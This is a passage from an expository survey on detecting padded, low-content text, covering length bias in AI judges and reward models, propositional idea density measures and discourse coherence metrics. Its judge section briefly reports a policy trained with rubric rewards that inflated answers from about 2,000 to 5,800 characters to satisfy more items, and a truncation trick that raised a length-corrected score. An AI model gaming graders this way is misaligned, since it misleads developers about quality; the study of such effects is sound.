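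Their correction applies the idea behind Arena's style control to an AI judge's verdicts. It predicts the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $q$ as $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where

$$x=(\theta_m-\theta_b)+\phi\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\sigma}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_q .$$

The $\theta$ terms are the models' general strengths, and the last term accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. The middle term is the effect of length. In it, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $\sigma$ is the typical spread of length differences, and $\phi$ is the weight the judge gives to length. Tanh levels off at 1, so each additional word matters less. If $\phi$ is 1 and the models are otherwise equal, an answer one $\sigma$ longer has a 68% chance of winning, and one two $\sigma$ longer has a 72% chance. Setting the middle term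 to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how the model would have done if both answers had been equally long.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the same prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although chance could explain a difference of that size (p = 0.07). The correction also created a new weakness. Cutting most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters raised its score from 3.7% to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. Limiting the size of the length weight reduced the score to 12.2%.

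*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* challenges the correction with human data. Twenty-five people who worked with language models compared GPT-4's answers under various prompts with its ordinary answers.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human win rate | AI judge's win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |

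In both rows, length control moved the result further from what people chose. This doesn't necessarily contradict the better match with Chatbot Arena, which was about ranking different models. A model that answers concisely leaves things out, and people noticed. The length-controlled rate estimates the result if the answers were equally long, so it discounts missing content as well as missing words.

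The paper explains the quality a judge perceives as roughly the sum of desirability and information mass. To test desirability, the researchers altered answers while keeping their conditional entropy, the paper's measure of information, about the same. An answer repeated three times won less than half the time against a single copy. Answers full of "broad, unrelated details" did much worse than ordinary ones. GPT-4 therefore did not judge answers by length alone, and it penalised obvious digressions even though they count as information under the entropy measure.

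This support for the theory is weaker than it looks, because desirability covers almost anything that could make an answer worse, so one can always say that a long answer lost because its desirability was low. The paper also includes a case in which GPT-4 failed as a judge. Comparing answers to a question about whether a tweet was offensive, it preferred one with hundreds of words on the importance of context, while people preferred a much shorter one.

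When the researchers asked GPT-4 for answers of set lengths, its win rate rose from 20.7% for answers under 200 words to 71.2% for those of 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67.0% for those of 800 to 1,000. Ten reward models all scored detailed answers above ordinary ones, and ordinary ones above concise ones. The paper presents that ordering as length bias, but a reward model that scored only content could also produce it, since detailed answers usually contain more of it.

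### Tests from 2026

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses a cleaner test that adds words without adding facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash elaborated on 50 answers, expanding them to about 2.8 times their length, and five AI judges then compared the long and short versions. An unbiased judge should call a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

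Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including the same five, on MT-Bench, a collection of ordinary model answers with human verdicts. They measured the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice. The two studies give very different impressions of the same models:

| AI judge | Net preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
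|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

All 21 correlations were below 0.011. Norman and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to length is now much less of a practical concern, but warn that they used only one set of instructions and one measure. Soumik's experiment is better evidence about padding, because length and content usually rise together in ordinary answers. Even a judge that scored only content should therefore choose the longer answer somewhat more often. A correlation near zero could equally result from a judge giving too little credit for useful detail or from one giving no credit for filler.

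Soumik also checked whether the judges recognised useful length by cutting 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their original length. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. Llama and the two Gemini models therefore rewarded useful words and filler alike, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 came closer to rewarding only useful words. The sample is small, Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, and one model wrote all the filler. None of the debiasing methods Soumik tried, such as asking the judge to reason step by step, reduced the preference for length in every model.

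Format had a larger effect than padding. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists) to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% on average. The judges all date from 2024 or 2025. Norman and colleagues included models from early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but we can't tell from their correlations how those models treat filler.

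Some newer reward models seem to be biased against verbose answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often reward models prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the correct solution is concise and when it is verbose. A model based on DeBERTa, an older architecture, chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose, which is consistent with rewarding length. Four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. The largest drop was from 81.2% to 56.2%, in a Llama-based model from AllenAI. The newer models' developers may have overcorrected for length, or the extra explanation may have made the solutions harder to assess.

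Developers can also give the judge a checklist, or rubric, hoping it will reward specific content instead of an overall impression. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a policy trained this way, and its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that required something to be present, but length was essentially unrelated to performance on items that required something to be absent. The evidence is correlational, and some of the added text was presumably useful. But when most items require only that a point appear somewhere in the answer, a policy loses little by adding text that might cover another one. According to the paper, longer answers also contain more claims, and each extra claim could be wrong.

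## Propositional density: counting ideas per word

AI judges and reward models score an answer as a whole, so padding can raise the score without adding content. A program that counts ideas might avoid this problem, and psychologists defined a countable "idea" long before language models existed. *Propositional density*, or idea density, is the number of propositions in a text divided by the number of words. This measure can also fail to detect padding, since it gives the empty answer about bread dough a far higher score than the informative one.

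### Where the measure came from

Walter Kintsch and Janice Keenan introduced propositional density in 1973 to study reading. In Kintsch's system, a proposition is a predicate with its arguments, such as a verb with its subject and object, and it can be true or false independently of other propositions. When researchers added propositions without changing the number of words, people read more slowly and remembered less, according to a review by Harrag, Sabil and colleagues (2024), *Propositional density*.

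Turner and Greene's 1977 handbook, which many human coders follow, divides propositions into three kinds. Predications are usually verbs with their arguments. Modifications describe, limit or negate something, mostly through adjectives and adverbs. Connections join ideas, mostly through conjunctions and prepositions. In a 2007 conference poster, Brown, Snodgrass and colleagues, in *Measuring Propositional Idea Density through Part-of-Speech Tagging*, coded the sentence "I called my dad because I was scared". It contains all three kinds:

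| Number | Proposition | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | called (I, dad) | Predication |
| 2 | my (dad) | Modification |
| 3 | because (1, 4) | Connection |
| 4 | scared (I) | Modification |

Four propositions in eight words give a density of 0.5. Neither the past tense nor the noun "dad" counts as a proposition. Kintsch treated common nouns much like names, though a logician might treat "dad" as a predicate that is true of only some people.

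Coders disagree about some details. In "very, very cold", one coder may count the second "very" because it adds emphasis, while another rejects it because it adds no information. Harrag and colleagues recommend clearer rules for such cases, including rules on what counts as a word.

### CPIDR: counting parts of speech

Coding by hand is slow, so Brown and colleagues wrote a program to do it, the Computerized Propositional Idea Density Rater (CPIDR, pronounced "spider"). Brown, Snodgrass and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic measurement of propositional idea density from part-of-speech tagging*, describe how version 3 works:

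1. A tagger labels each word with its part of speech.
2. The program marks the words that usually express propositions. These are mainly verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, but also numerals, possessives and relative pronouns such as "which".
3. A set of 37 rules corrects the count, and the program divides the result by the number of words.

Many of the rules count several words as one proposition when they express a single idea. "May have been singing" counts as one proposition, and "may not have been singing" as two, because "not" is a separate idea. "Either ... or" counts once. A linking verb before an adjective doesn't count, so excluding "was" reduces the count for "I called my dad because I was scared" from five to four.

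Brown and colleagues compared CPIDR with human coders on the last ten sentences of each of 80 spoken recollections of the morning of 11 September 2001. The program's counts correlated at 0.97 with the counts two coders agreed on, while individual coders' counts correlated at only 0.82 with one another. Unlike human coders, CPIDR also gives the same sentence the same score every time.

The figure of 0.97 probably overstates how well CPIDR measures density, because it compares total proposition counts, not propositions per word. Longer transcripts contain more propositions, so a simple word count would probably also have correlated well with the coders' counts. Sirts, Piguet and Johnson (2017) later tested CPIDR on example sentences from two coding manuals and found a rank correlation of 0.80 between its counts and manual ones (*Idea density for predicting Alzheimer's disease from transcribed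 speech*).

### Scoring the two answers about bread dough

Answer A was "Yeast eats sugar in the dough and releases carbon dioxide, which gluten traps." Answer B was "Rising is a truly important and deeply fascinating process that clearly depends on many different and closely connected factors." The simplest version of the measure counts five parts of speech and applies no correction rules:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
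|---|---|---|
| Verbs | eats, releases, traps | is, depends |
| Adjectives | none | important, fascinating, many, different, connected |
| Adverbs | none | truly, deeply, clearly, closely |
| Prepositions | in | on |
| Conjunctions | and | and, and |
| Propositions | 5 | 14 |
| Words | 13 | 19 |
| Density | 0.38 | 0.74 |

The empty answer scores almost twice as high as the informative one. It also scores higher under CPIDR's rules. CPIDR counts "which" in Answer A and "that" in Answer B as propositions, so unless a later rule removes them, the scores rise to 6/13 (0.46) and 15/19 (0.79). The "is" in Answer B still counts because CPIDR drops it before an adjective but keeps it before a noun phrase such as "a truly important ... process".

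Better software would not solve the problem, because a human coder following Turner and Greene would also count most of Answer B's modifiers. Brown and colleagues count "very" separately from "large" in the sentence "The old gray mare has a very large nose" because the nose could be large without being very large. By the same reasoning, rising could be important without being truly important, so "truly" counts as an idea.

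Modifiers inflate density because each one adds 1 to both the number of propositions and the number of words. If a text has $p$ propositions in $n$ words, and $p$ is smaller than $n$, then adding $k$ modifiers always raises the score:

$$\frac{p+k}{n+k}>\frac{p}{n}.$$

For example, Answer A could become "Hungry yeast busily eats sweet sugar in the soft dough and releases carbon dioxide, which gluten traps." The four new words add nothing to the explanation of why dough rises, but they raise the raw density from 5/13 (0.38) to 9/17 (0.53), when a density score meant to detect padding should fall.

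Specific nouns tend to lower the score, because they add words without adding propositions. "Yeast releases gas" has one proposition in three words (0.33), while the more specific "Yeast releases carbon dioxide gas" has one in five (0.20). CPIDR usually ignores nouns that modify other nouns, although Turner and Greene sometimes count them. The *CPIDR 5.1 User Manual* (Covington, 2012) defends ignoring "Merino" in "Merino sheep", arguing that readers who know the term probably treat it as a single compound word.

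The measure therefore misses loss of detail, which is the most important thing for a test of emptiness to detect. The vaguer version of Answer A, "Yeast makes a gas in the dough, and that gas makes it rise", still has five propositions in 13 words, so its raw density is the same as Answer A's. The false version, in which yeast releases carbon monoxide, also has the same raw density.

### Repeated ideas and DEPID

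Repeating a whole text doesn't change its density either, because the proposition and word counts both double. Answer A written twice has 10 propositions in 26 words, which is still 0.38. CPIDR has an optional speech mode that ignores most repetitions, but Covington recommends it for unedited speech transcripts, where people restart sentences and use fillers.

Sirts and colleagues developed a program called DEPID that handles repetition more systematically. It uses a parser to find the grammatical links between words, such as the link between "large" and "nose", instead of counting parts of speech. It counts 20 types of link that usually express propositions and divides the total by the number of words. On the sentences from the coding manuals, its counts had a rank correlation of 0.84 with manual counts, slightly better than CPIDR's 0.80.

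DEPID still gives the empty answer about bread dough the higher score. Applying its list of links by hand gives Answer A four propositions (0.31 per word) and Answer B twelve (0.63). The list leaves out links between verbs and their objects, although Sirts and colleagues include them in their worked examples. Counting these links would raise Answer A to seven propositions (0.54), still less than Answer B.

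A variant called DEPID-R counts each distinct link only once. If a speaker says "I had a happy life" and later "I've had a very happy life", the second sentence adds only the link between "very" and "happy". Writing Answer A twice would halve its DEPID-R score, from 4/13 to 4/26. This fixes one of the clearest faults of propositional density, but only when the repetition uses the same words. "Yeast consumes sugar" would count as a new idea after "Yeast eats sugar", because the program compares words instead of meanings. DEPID-R also leaves Answer B's score unchanged, since it never repeats a link.

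### Semantic idea density: counting expected content

*Semantic idea density* counts only content units that researchers have chosen in advance for a particular task. A common task is describing the "Cookie Theft" picture, a scene of children taking cookies while a woman dries dishes. Sirts and colleagues report that lists for this picture contain 7 to 25 units, including objects such as "cookie" and actions such as "woman drying dishes". The score is the number of units a speaker mentions divided by the number of words.

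For the question about bread dough, a list might contain yeast, sugar, carbon dioxide and gluten. Answer A mentions all four in 13 words, a score of 0.31, while Answer B mentions none and scores 0. The version about hungry yeast takes 17 words to mention the same four and scores 0.24, so this measure correctly penalises padding.

However, someone has to write a list for every question, and an answer gets no credit for a good point that isn't on the list. The score also ignores how the units fit together. "Gluten eats carbon dioxide and releases sugar, which yeast traps" is nonsense, but it mentions all four units in ten words and scores 0.40, higher than Answer A. Later methods that extract claims from an answer avoid this fault because they keep the relationships between the units.

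Sirts and colleagues used an automatic version, developed by Yancheva and Rudzicz, that doesn't need a list. It groups nouns and verbs with related meanings into clusters, then counts the words that fall close enough to a cluster. In a set of autobiographical interviews, most nouns and verbs qualified, so the score was close to the share of nouns and verbs in the text. Using that share alone, Answer A scores 9/13 (0.69) and Answer B 5/19 (0.26). This ranks the answers correctly, but vague nouns count as much as specific ones, so "Factors influence processes" would get a perfect score.

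### The Nun Study and research on dementia

Interest in propositional density grew after the Nun Study, which compared autobiographies that Catholic sisters had written as young women with their health in old age. The researchers classed the least dense third of the autobiographies as low-density and the rest as high-density. In *Linguistic ability in early life and cognitive function and Alzheimer's disease in late life*, Snowdon, Kemper and colleagues (1996) reported on 14 sisters who had died. Brain tissue examinations confirmed Alzheimer's disease in all of those who had written low-density autobiographies and none of the others. Sirts and colleagues describe a larger comparison of 25 sisters who had died. Ten had Alzheimer's disease, and most of those ten had written low-density autobiographies.

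These results rest on few deaths, but later work supports them. Nicholson's *Poor Linguistic Ability May Indicate Risk of Alzheimer's* describes a study of 74 nuns who died an average of 62 years after writing their essays, which again linked weaker language early in life to dementia. A study of medical school admission essays also found lower density among people who later developed Alzheimer's disease.

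Density seems to be a fairly stable trait of a writer. *Rapid adaptation of predictive models during language comprehension* (Bornkessel-Schlesewsky, Sharrad and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which density was unrelated to level of education or to school grades in English and maths. It also cites a study of texts from over 19,000 people, in which density stayed fairly steady through adulthood and declined in old age. *Idea Density and Grammatical Complexity as Neurocognitive Markers* (Iacono and Feltis, 2025) nevertheless advises researchers to account for education and second-language use.

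The measure works less well at recognising dementia in people who already have it. Speech in Alzheimer's disease is a useful comparison for AI text because it is often fluent and grammatical but empty, with repeated ideas and vague sentences. Sirts and colleagues compared how 169 patients and 98 healthy controls described the Cookie Theft picture, and how 20 patients and 20 healthy controls talked about their lives.

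| Average density | Picture: patients | Picture: controls | Life stories: patients | Life stories: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPIDR | 0.518 | 0.491 | 0.524 | 0.532 |
| DEPID | 0.371 | 0.356 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| DEPID-R | 0.339 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| DEPID-R with extra filters | 0.168 | 0.194 | 0.291 | 0.337 |
| Semantic idea density, automatic | 0.380 | 0.427 | 0.346 | 0.385 |

On the picture task, CPIDR and DEPID both gave the patients significantly higher scores than the controls. This is the same kind of mistake as ranking Answer B above Answer A. Sirts and colleagues found that the patients used vague sentences more often, such as "they're doing more things on the outside". These sentences have plenty of grammatical structure, so both programs count what the researchers call "pseudo-ideas".

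To correct this, they used a separate program, SpeciTeller, to score how specific each sentence was, and ignored the propositions in the vaguest sentences. For the picture task, they also ignored "and", which speakers often used as filler, and sentences with "I" or "you" as the subject, which were usually not about the picture. With these filters, the patients scored significantly lower than the controls. On the life stories, removing repeated ideas alone produced a significant difference.

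The picture result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the filters after seeing that the scores were the opposite of what they expected. They also didn't report how much each filter improved the scores. If most of the improvement came from removing vague sentences, it was due to SpeciTeller rather than to counting propositions.

A smaller study provides similar evidence. Shibata, Ito and colleagues (2018), in *Idea density in Japanese for the early detection of dementia*, recorded 42 Japanese patients and compared the idea density of their speech with their scores on a standard cognitive test. When a linguist counted the ideas by hand, the correlation was essentially zero (−0.039). When the researchers machine-translated the speech into English and applied DEPID-R, leaving out vague sentences, the correlation was 0.473 with the best of three translation systems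 and 0.334 and 0.365 with the other two. Translation also changed the words and how many there were, so filtering may not explain all of the improvement.

Anyone applying the measure to AI text should check which version they have. The free Python library *ideadensity*, available on PyPI, includes CPIDR, DEPID and DEPID-R. Its CPIDR found 434 propositions in 847 words of test text, against 436 for the original program. However, the library lacks the SpeciTeller filter, so it still counts the pseudo-ideas in vague sentences.

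Even with the filters, density was only modestly useful for diagnosis. Sirts and colleagues trained classifiers to separate patients from controls and reported F-scores, which combine precision and recall into a score out of 100. On the picture task, the classifier scored 60.0 using filtered propositional density, 70.5 using semantic density, and 72.2 using both. A simple classifier using the frequencies of individual nouns and verbs scored 79.3. On the life stories, where the content was harder to predict, propositional density scored 77.6 and semantic density 72.3.

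*A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density* compares CPIDR's scores with a measure of content based on word meanings. The correlation between the two was 0.053 in speech from 30 people, so they appear to measure different things. CPIDR's scores also did not reliably separate people who later developed psychosis (average 0.561) from those who did not (0.574). The sample is small, but these results do not support using propositional density as a general measure of content.

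### Genre, audience and length

Density also depends on the kind of text and its audience. Harrag and colleagues report that writing tends to be denser than speech, and that stories differ in density from picture descriptions and explanations.

In Covington (2009), *Idea Density*, CPIDR scored 14 documents about inflation and US monetary policy. The news reports and introductory articles all scored below 0.5, the documents for experienced economic decision makers all scored above it, and research papers fell on both sides. Scores ranged from 0.434, for a Bloomberg News report, to 0.533, for a speech by Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. Covington assigned the genres informally, and 14 documents are too few to establish firm norms.

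Covington's examples of low and high density show why a higher score need not mean more information. The low-density sentence, from Bloomberg, reports that a longer factory workweek added 0.12 percentage points to an economic index in July. The high-density one, from Greenspan, makes the general point that investors perceive less risk in familiar surroundings. The Bloomberg sentence is more specific and much easier to check.

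Covington interprets density as the pace at which a text gives readers material to process. Experts can cope with a faster pace because they already know many of the ideas. Someone who has never baked bread may therefore learn more from a less dense explanation. An AI developer who rewarded higher density could make answers harder for beginners without making them more informative.

Comparisons between writers also need long samples. CPIDR 5.1 reports a 95% confidence interval based on the standard error of a proportion. For a sample of $n$ words with density $d$, the usual formula is

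$$d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}}.$$

At a density of 0.5, a 100-word sample has a margin of error of about 0.10 in either direction, as large as the gap between the Bloomberg report and Greenspan's speech. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes almost 400 words. This uncertainty applies to a text used as a sample of how a person or model usually writes, not to the score of one particular answer, so making Answers A and B longer would not fix the comparison between them.

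### Why a clue about the writer is not a measure of the text

A link between density and brain health does not show that denser texts are more useful. Shaky handwriting can be a symptom of Parkinson's disease, but it doesn't show whether a letter is worth reading. Similarly, density could predict dementia in the Nun Study as long as it varied with something about the writer's brain, whether or not the ideas in the essays were new to a reader or answered a question.

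The link may also depend on how hard it is to produce language. Psychologists treat density as a sign of how efficiently a person puts information into words. Harrag and colleagues describe research suggesting that older people produce fewer ideas per word partly because they find it harder to select and organise ideas. A language model can attach "truly important" and "deeply fascinating" to any topic, whether or not its answer explains anything. The findings about people therefore give no reason to expect a model's denser answers to contain more substance.

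Researchers nevertheless use the measure to compare human and AI text, including as a possible sign of AI "slop". In September 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues reported an experiment in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. Groups of 24 members, a mix of people and AI agents, described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. Members saw a partner's description after each round and gradually settled on shared wording. The researchers then compared the final descriptions from groups that were 12.5% AI agents with those from groups that were 75% agents.

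Density fell from 5.419 propositions per ten words in the groups with few agents to 5.321 in the groups with many. The paper describes the larger groups' descriptions as "information-sparse", but the difference is less than 2% and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The evidence may also be weaker than the p-value of 0.020 suggests, because the test appears to treat the descriptions as independent, although the players had spent 40 rounds adapting to one another. Chen and colleagues used a raw part-of-speech count that excluded auxiliary verbs but applied none of CPIDR's other corrections.

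The content of the descriptions changed far more than their density. Players in groups with few agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those in groups with many agents favoured "triangle" and "square". An AI judge scored from 0 to 1 how far each description compared the shape to something in the real world, and the average fell from 0.802 to 0.050. Propositional density barely reflected this change because a sentence about triangles can have as many verbs, modifiers and connections as one about a rabbit.

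## Discourse coherence: measuring how sentences connect

Propositional density doesn't depend on sentence order. An answer with its sentences shuffled has the same number of propositions and words, even if it no longer makes sense. Coherence measures are meant to capture the connections between sentences, which shuffling destroys. They are good at detecting jumbled text, but an empty answer that stays on topic can score higher than an informative one.

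The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example of two sentences that fail to connect: "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach." A reader may try to connect them by imagining a spinach shortage in France. A second sentence about a conference John had to attend would give the reason for his trip. Nearby sentences can connect by sharing a topic, by mentioning the same people or things, or through a relation such as reason or contrast. Researchers have developed a family of measures for each type of connection.

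### Similarity between neighbouring sentences

Foltz, Kintsch and Landauer (1998), in *The Measurement of Textual Coherence with Latent Semantic Analysis*, scored coherence by comparing the meanings of adjoining stretches of text. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, based on the company the word keeps. The method has four steps:

1. Count how often each word occurs in each document of a large collection.
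2. Compress the resulting table, typically to between 100 and 300 dimensions, so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors.
3. Average the vectors of the words in each sentence to get a vector for the sentence.
4. Compute the cosine between each sentence's vector and the next one's, then average the cosines.

For a text $T$ with sentence vectors $\mathbf{s}_1,\dots,\mathbf{s}_n$, the score is

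$$\text{coherence}(T)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\cos(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}_{i+1}),\qquad \cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Two sentences can therefore score as similar without sharing a word. Newer versions still use the cosine but replace the averaged word vectors with sentence embeddings, which a neural network computes from the whole sentence. Averaging gives "Yeast eats sugar" and "Sugar eats yeast" the same vector, but their sentence embeddings can differ.

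In *Latent semantic analysis for text-based research*, Foltz (1996) reports an early test that used four versions of a text on heart disease. The mean LSA cosine was 0.177 for the version with the fewest connections, 0.242 for the one with the most, and in between for the other two. Readers' comprehension rose with this score ($r^2$ = 0.853) but was almost unrelated to a simpler score based on shared words. Foltz gives the LSA result as significant at the 5% level, but with only four texts, the usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.08.

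The writers produced the more coherent versions by replacing pronouns with noun phrases and adding descriptive detail, topic headings and sentences linking the paragraphs. These additions helped people learn about the heart. In an answer to a cardiologist, many of them would be padding, but they would still raise the mean cosine.

### The entity grid

In *Modeling Local Coherence*, Barzilay and Lapata (2008) track the people and things a text mentions instead of its general topic. Their entity grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity. Each cell shows the entity's role in that sentence: S for subject, O for object, X for any other role and a dash if the entity is absent.

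Here is the grid for a three-sentence version of Answer A: "Yeast eats sugar in the dough. Yeast releases carbon dioxide. Gluten traps the carbon dioxide."

| Sentence | Yeast | Sugar | Dough | Carbon dioxide | Gluten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | X | – | – |
| 2 | S | – | – | O | – |
| 3 | – | – | – | O | S |

The next step is to read down each column and record each transition from one sentence to the next. The yeast column goes from S to S, then from S to absent. Five columns with two steps each make ten transitions, so a type of transition that occurs once has a frequency of 0.1. The right-hand column below shows the result of moving the sentence about gluten to the beginning.

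| Transition | Original order | Gluten sentence first |
|---|---|---|
| S to S | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| O to O | 0.1 | 0 |
| S to absent | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Absent to S | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| O to absent | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Absent to O | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| X to absent | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Absent to X | 0 | 0.1 |
| Absent to absent | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In the original order, carbon dioxide is an object in two consecutive sentences. The new order puts the sentence about sugar between them, so the O-to-O transition disappears.

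Barzilay and Lapata calculated a text's coherence score as a weighted sum of its transition frequencies. They trained a program to find weights that would give an original text a higher score than a shuffled copy. They expected coherent texts to have a few entities that recur in prominent roles and many that appear only briefly.

### Trees of relations

Two sentences can also connect through an argument without sharing any entity. Rhetorical structure theory, which William Mann and Sandra Thompson introduced in the 1980s, describes these connections. It divides a text into units, roughly clauses, and joins them with relations such as cause, elaboration and contrast. In most relations, one unit, the nucleus, is more central to the writer's purpose, and the other, the satellite, supports it. Others, such as contrast, join two units of equal weight.

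Take this short text, with its units numbered: "(1) Dough rises (2) because yeast releases carbon dioxide, (3) which gluten traps. (4) Matzo stays flat (5) because bakers add no yeast." One common kind of parser reads the units from left to right and puts them on a stack. At each point it either adds the next unit or joins the top two items into a larger one, until a single tree remains:

| Join | Items joined | Relation |
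|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and 3 | Elaboration: 3 adds detail to 2 |
| Second | 1 and 2–3 | Cause: 2–3 explains 1 |
| Third | 4 and 5 | Cause: 5 explains 4 |
| Fourth | 1–3 and 4–5 | Contrast, with equal weight |

To turn a discourse tree into a score, researchers train a program to predict coherence from features of the tree, such as which relations occur. Some use a simpler scheme, the Penn Discourse Treebank, which labels the relation between two stretches of text but does not build a tree for the whole text.

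Errors in the labels carry over into the score, and the labels are often wrong. Li and Carenini (2025), in *BeDiscovER*, asked language models to choose the relation between two stretches of text from a list of 17. On data annotated using rhetorical structure theory, GPT-5-mini was right 46.6% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the best system trained specifically for the task. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so today's larger models may do better.

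Coh-Metrix, a web-based program, calculates many such indices at once. According to *Using Latent Semantic Analysis to Measure Coherence* (2010), it covers dozens of aspects of cohesion, including how often sentences refer to the same things and how well the text marks causes. Later versions also use principal component analysis to combine indices that tend to rise and fall together into a few broader scores. One of these measures referential cohesion, and another measures how concrete the words are. The concreteness score doesn't measure how sentences connect, but it would probably separate Answer A from Answer B better than the cohesion scores would. Anyone who uses Coh-Metrix to look for empty text should therefore report the scores separately.

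### Tests on shuffled texts and human grades

Researchers usually validate a coherence measure by checking whether it scores an original text higher than a shuffled copy. Guessing would be right half the time. The test takes little work because nobody has to grade the texts. Barzilay and Lapata ran it on about 2,000 pairs from news reports of earthquakes and about 2,000 from official reports of aviation accidents.

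| Measure | Earthquakes | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity grid, full version | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Entity grid, matching only identical nouns | 83.0% | 89.9% |
| Mean cosine with LSA | 81.0% | 87.3% |

The full version uses software that identifies when different phrases, such as "Menglian county" and "the remote region", refer to the same thing. It is close to useless on shuffled text, so Barzilay and Lapata ran it on the originals before shuffling them. The second row better indicates how the grid would perform on text that is already jumbled.

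The grid's accuracy also depended heavily on genre. When Barzilay and Lapata trained it on earthquake reports and tested it on accident reports, accuracy fell to 67.0%. When they swapped the two genres, it was 69.7%. They suggest that the transitions reflect a genre's style as well as coherence. Training on a mixture of both genres restored most of the accuracy, so a developer would need training examples of each kind of answer the measure will score.

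Neural networks have since almost solved the shuffle test. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (Liu and Strube, 2025) cites a 2021 result of 97.88%. Putting shuffled sentences back in order is harder. Li and Carenini found that GPT-5-mini restored the exact order in 75.7% of a set of short stories, but in only 17.8% of abstracts from the US National Science Foundation.

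Predicting human grades is also much harder than telling an original text from a shuffled copy. Liu and Strube trained models to grade texts as low, medium or high. They linked two sentences if both mentioned the same thing or if a parser found a relation between them, then gave the model these links along with the text. The table shows how often the predicted grade matched the human grade when they used RoBERTa, an older and fairly small language model.

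| Information given to the model | Emails, forum posts and reviews | Stories by GPT-3 | Essays by English learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 60.1% | 60.6% | 75.1% |
| Text and shared entities | 61.8% | 63.1% | 77.4% |
| Text and relations | 62.5% | 63.7% | 77.7% |
| Text and both | 63.2% | 66.2% | 78.7% |

Entities and relations each improved the results, and combining them improved the results further. A version based on Llama 3.1 reached 69.1% on the stories. But more than half of the stories had the top grade, so always answering "high" would have been right more than half the time. The results look best on the essays, but those grades come from essay scoring and also reflect qualities other than coherence.

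The gap between about 98% on shuffled texts and 63% on everyday writing shows that the shuffle test measures little of what readers mean by coherence. People who call an email disjointed seldom mean that its sentences are in random order. Barzilay and Lapata acknowledged in 2008 that shuffling only partly imitates the faults of machine-written text. The automatic summaries of the time had other faults, such as pronouns that referred to nothing and sentences unrelated to the topic.

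### Disorganised speech and empty speech

Coherence measures are useful in psychiatry because some people with schizophrenia speak in a disorganised way, moving between ideas with no clear link. *A machine learning approach to predicting psychosis using semantic density* cites work by Elvevåg and colleagues, who found that when people listed words of a given kind, the cosine between neighbouring words was lower for patients than for healthy people. The same was true of sets of words from interviews.

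Other researchers have tried to use coherence to predict illness. *A Comprehensive Review of Computational Methods for Automatic Prediction of Schizophrenia* describes a 2015 study by Bedi, Corcoran and colleagues, who analysed interviews with young people at high risk of psychosis. They combined LSA coherence with two grammatical features, the length of the longest phrase and the use of words such as "the" and "which". Their classifier correctly predicted the outcome for all 34 participants, but only five developed psychosis, too few to establish how well it would work on new patients.

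Psychiatrists also recognise a form of speech that closely resembles the empty answers of language models. In *Thought, Language, and Communication Disorders*, Andreasen (1979) defined the disorders of speech that clinicians observe, and found that clinicians could apply most of the definitions reliably. In one of these disorders, "poverty of content of speech", the patient talks at adequate length but conveys little information, because the speech is vague, repetitive or too abstract. An interviewer may notice it when a long reply hasn't answered the question, or when a sentence or two would have covered everything in it. Andreasen distinguished this from "poverty of speech", in which the patient says very little.

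Speech that is poor in content can still be well organised. Someone can talk for five minutes about how important family is, with every sentence following smoothly from the last, and tell the interviewer nothing about their own family. A coherence measure would not detect this problem, which Answer B shares. Clinicians' experience with empty speech and disorganised speech is therefore a good reason to measure content and coherence separately in AI text as well.

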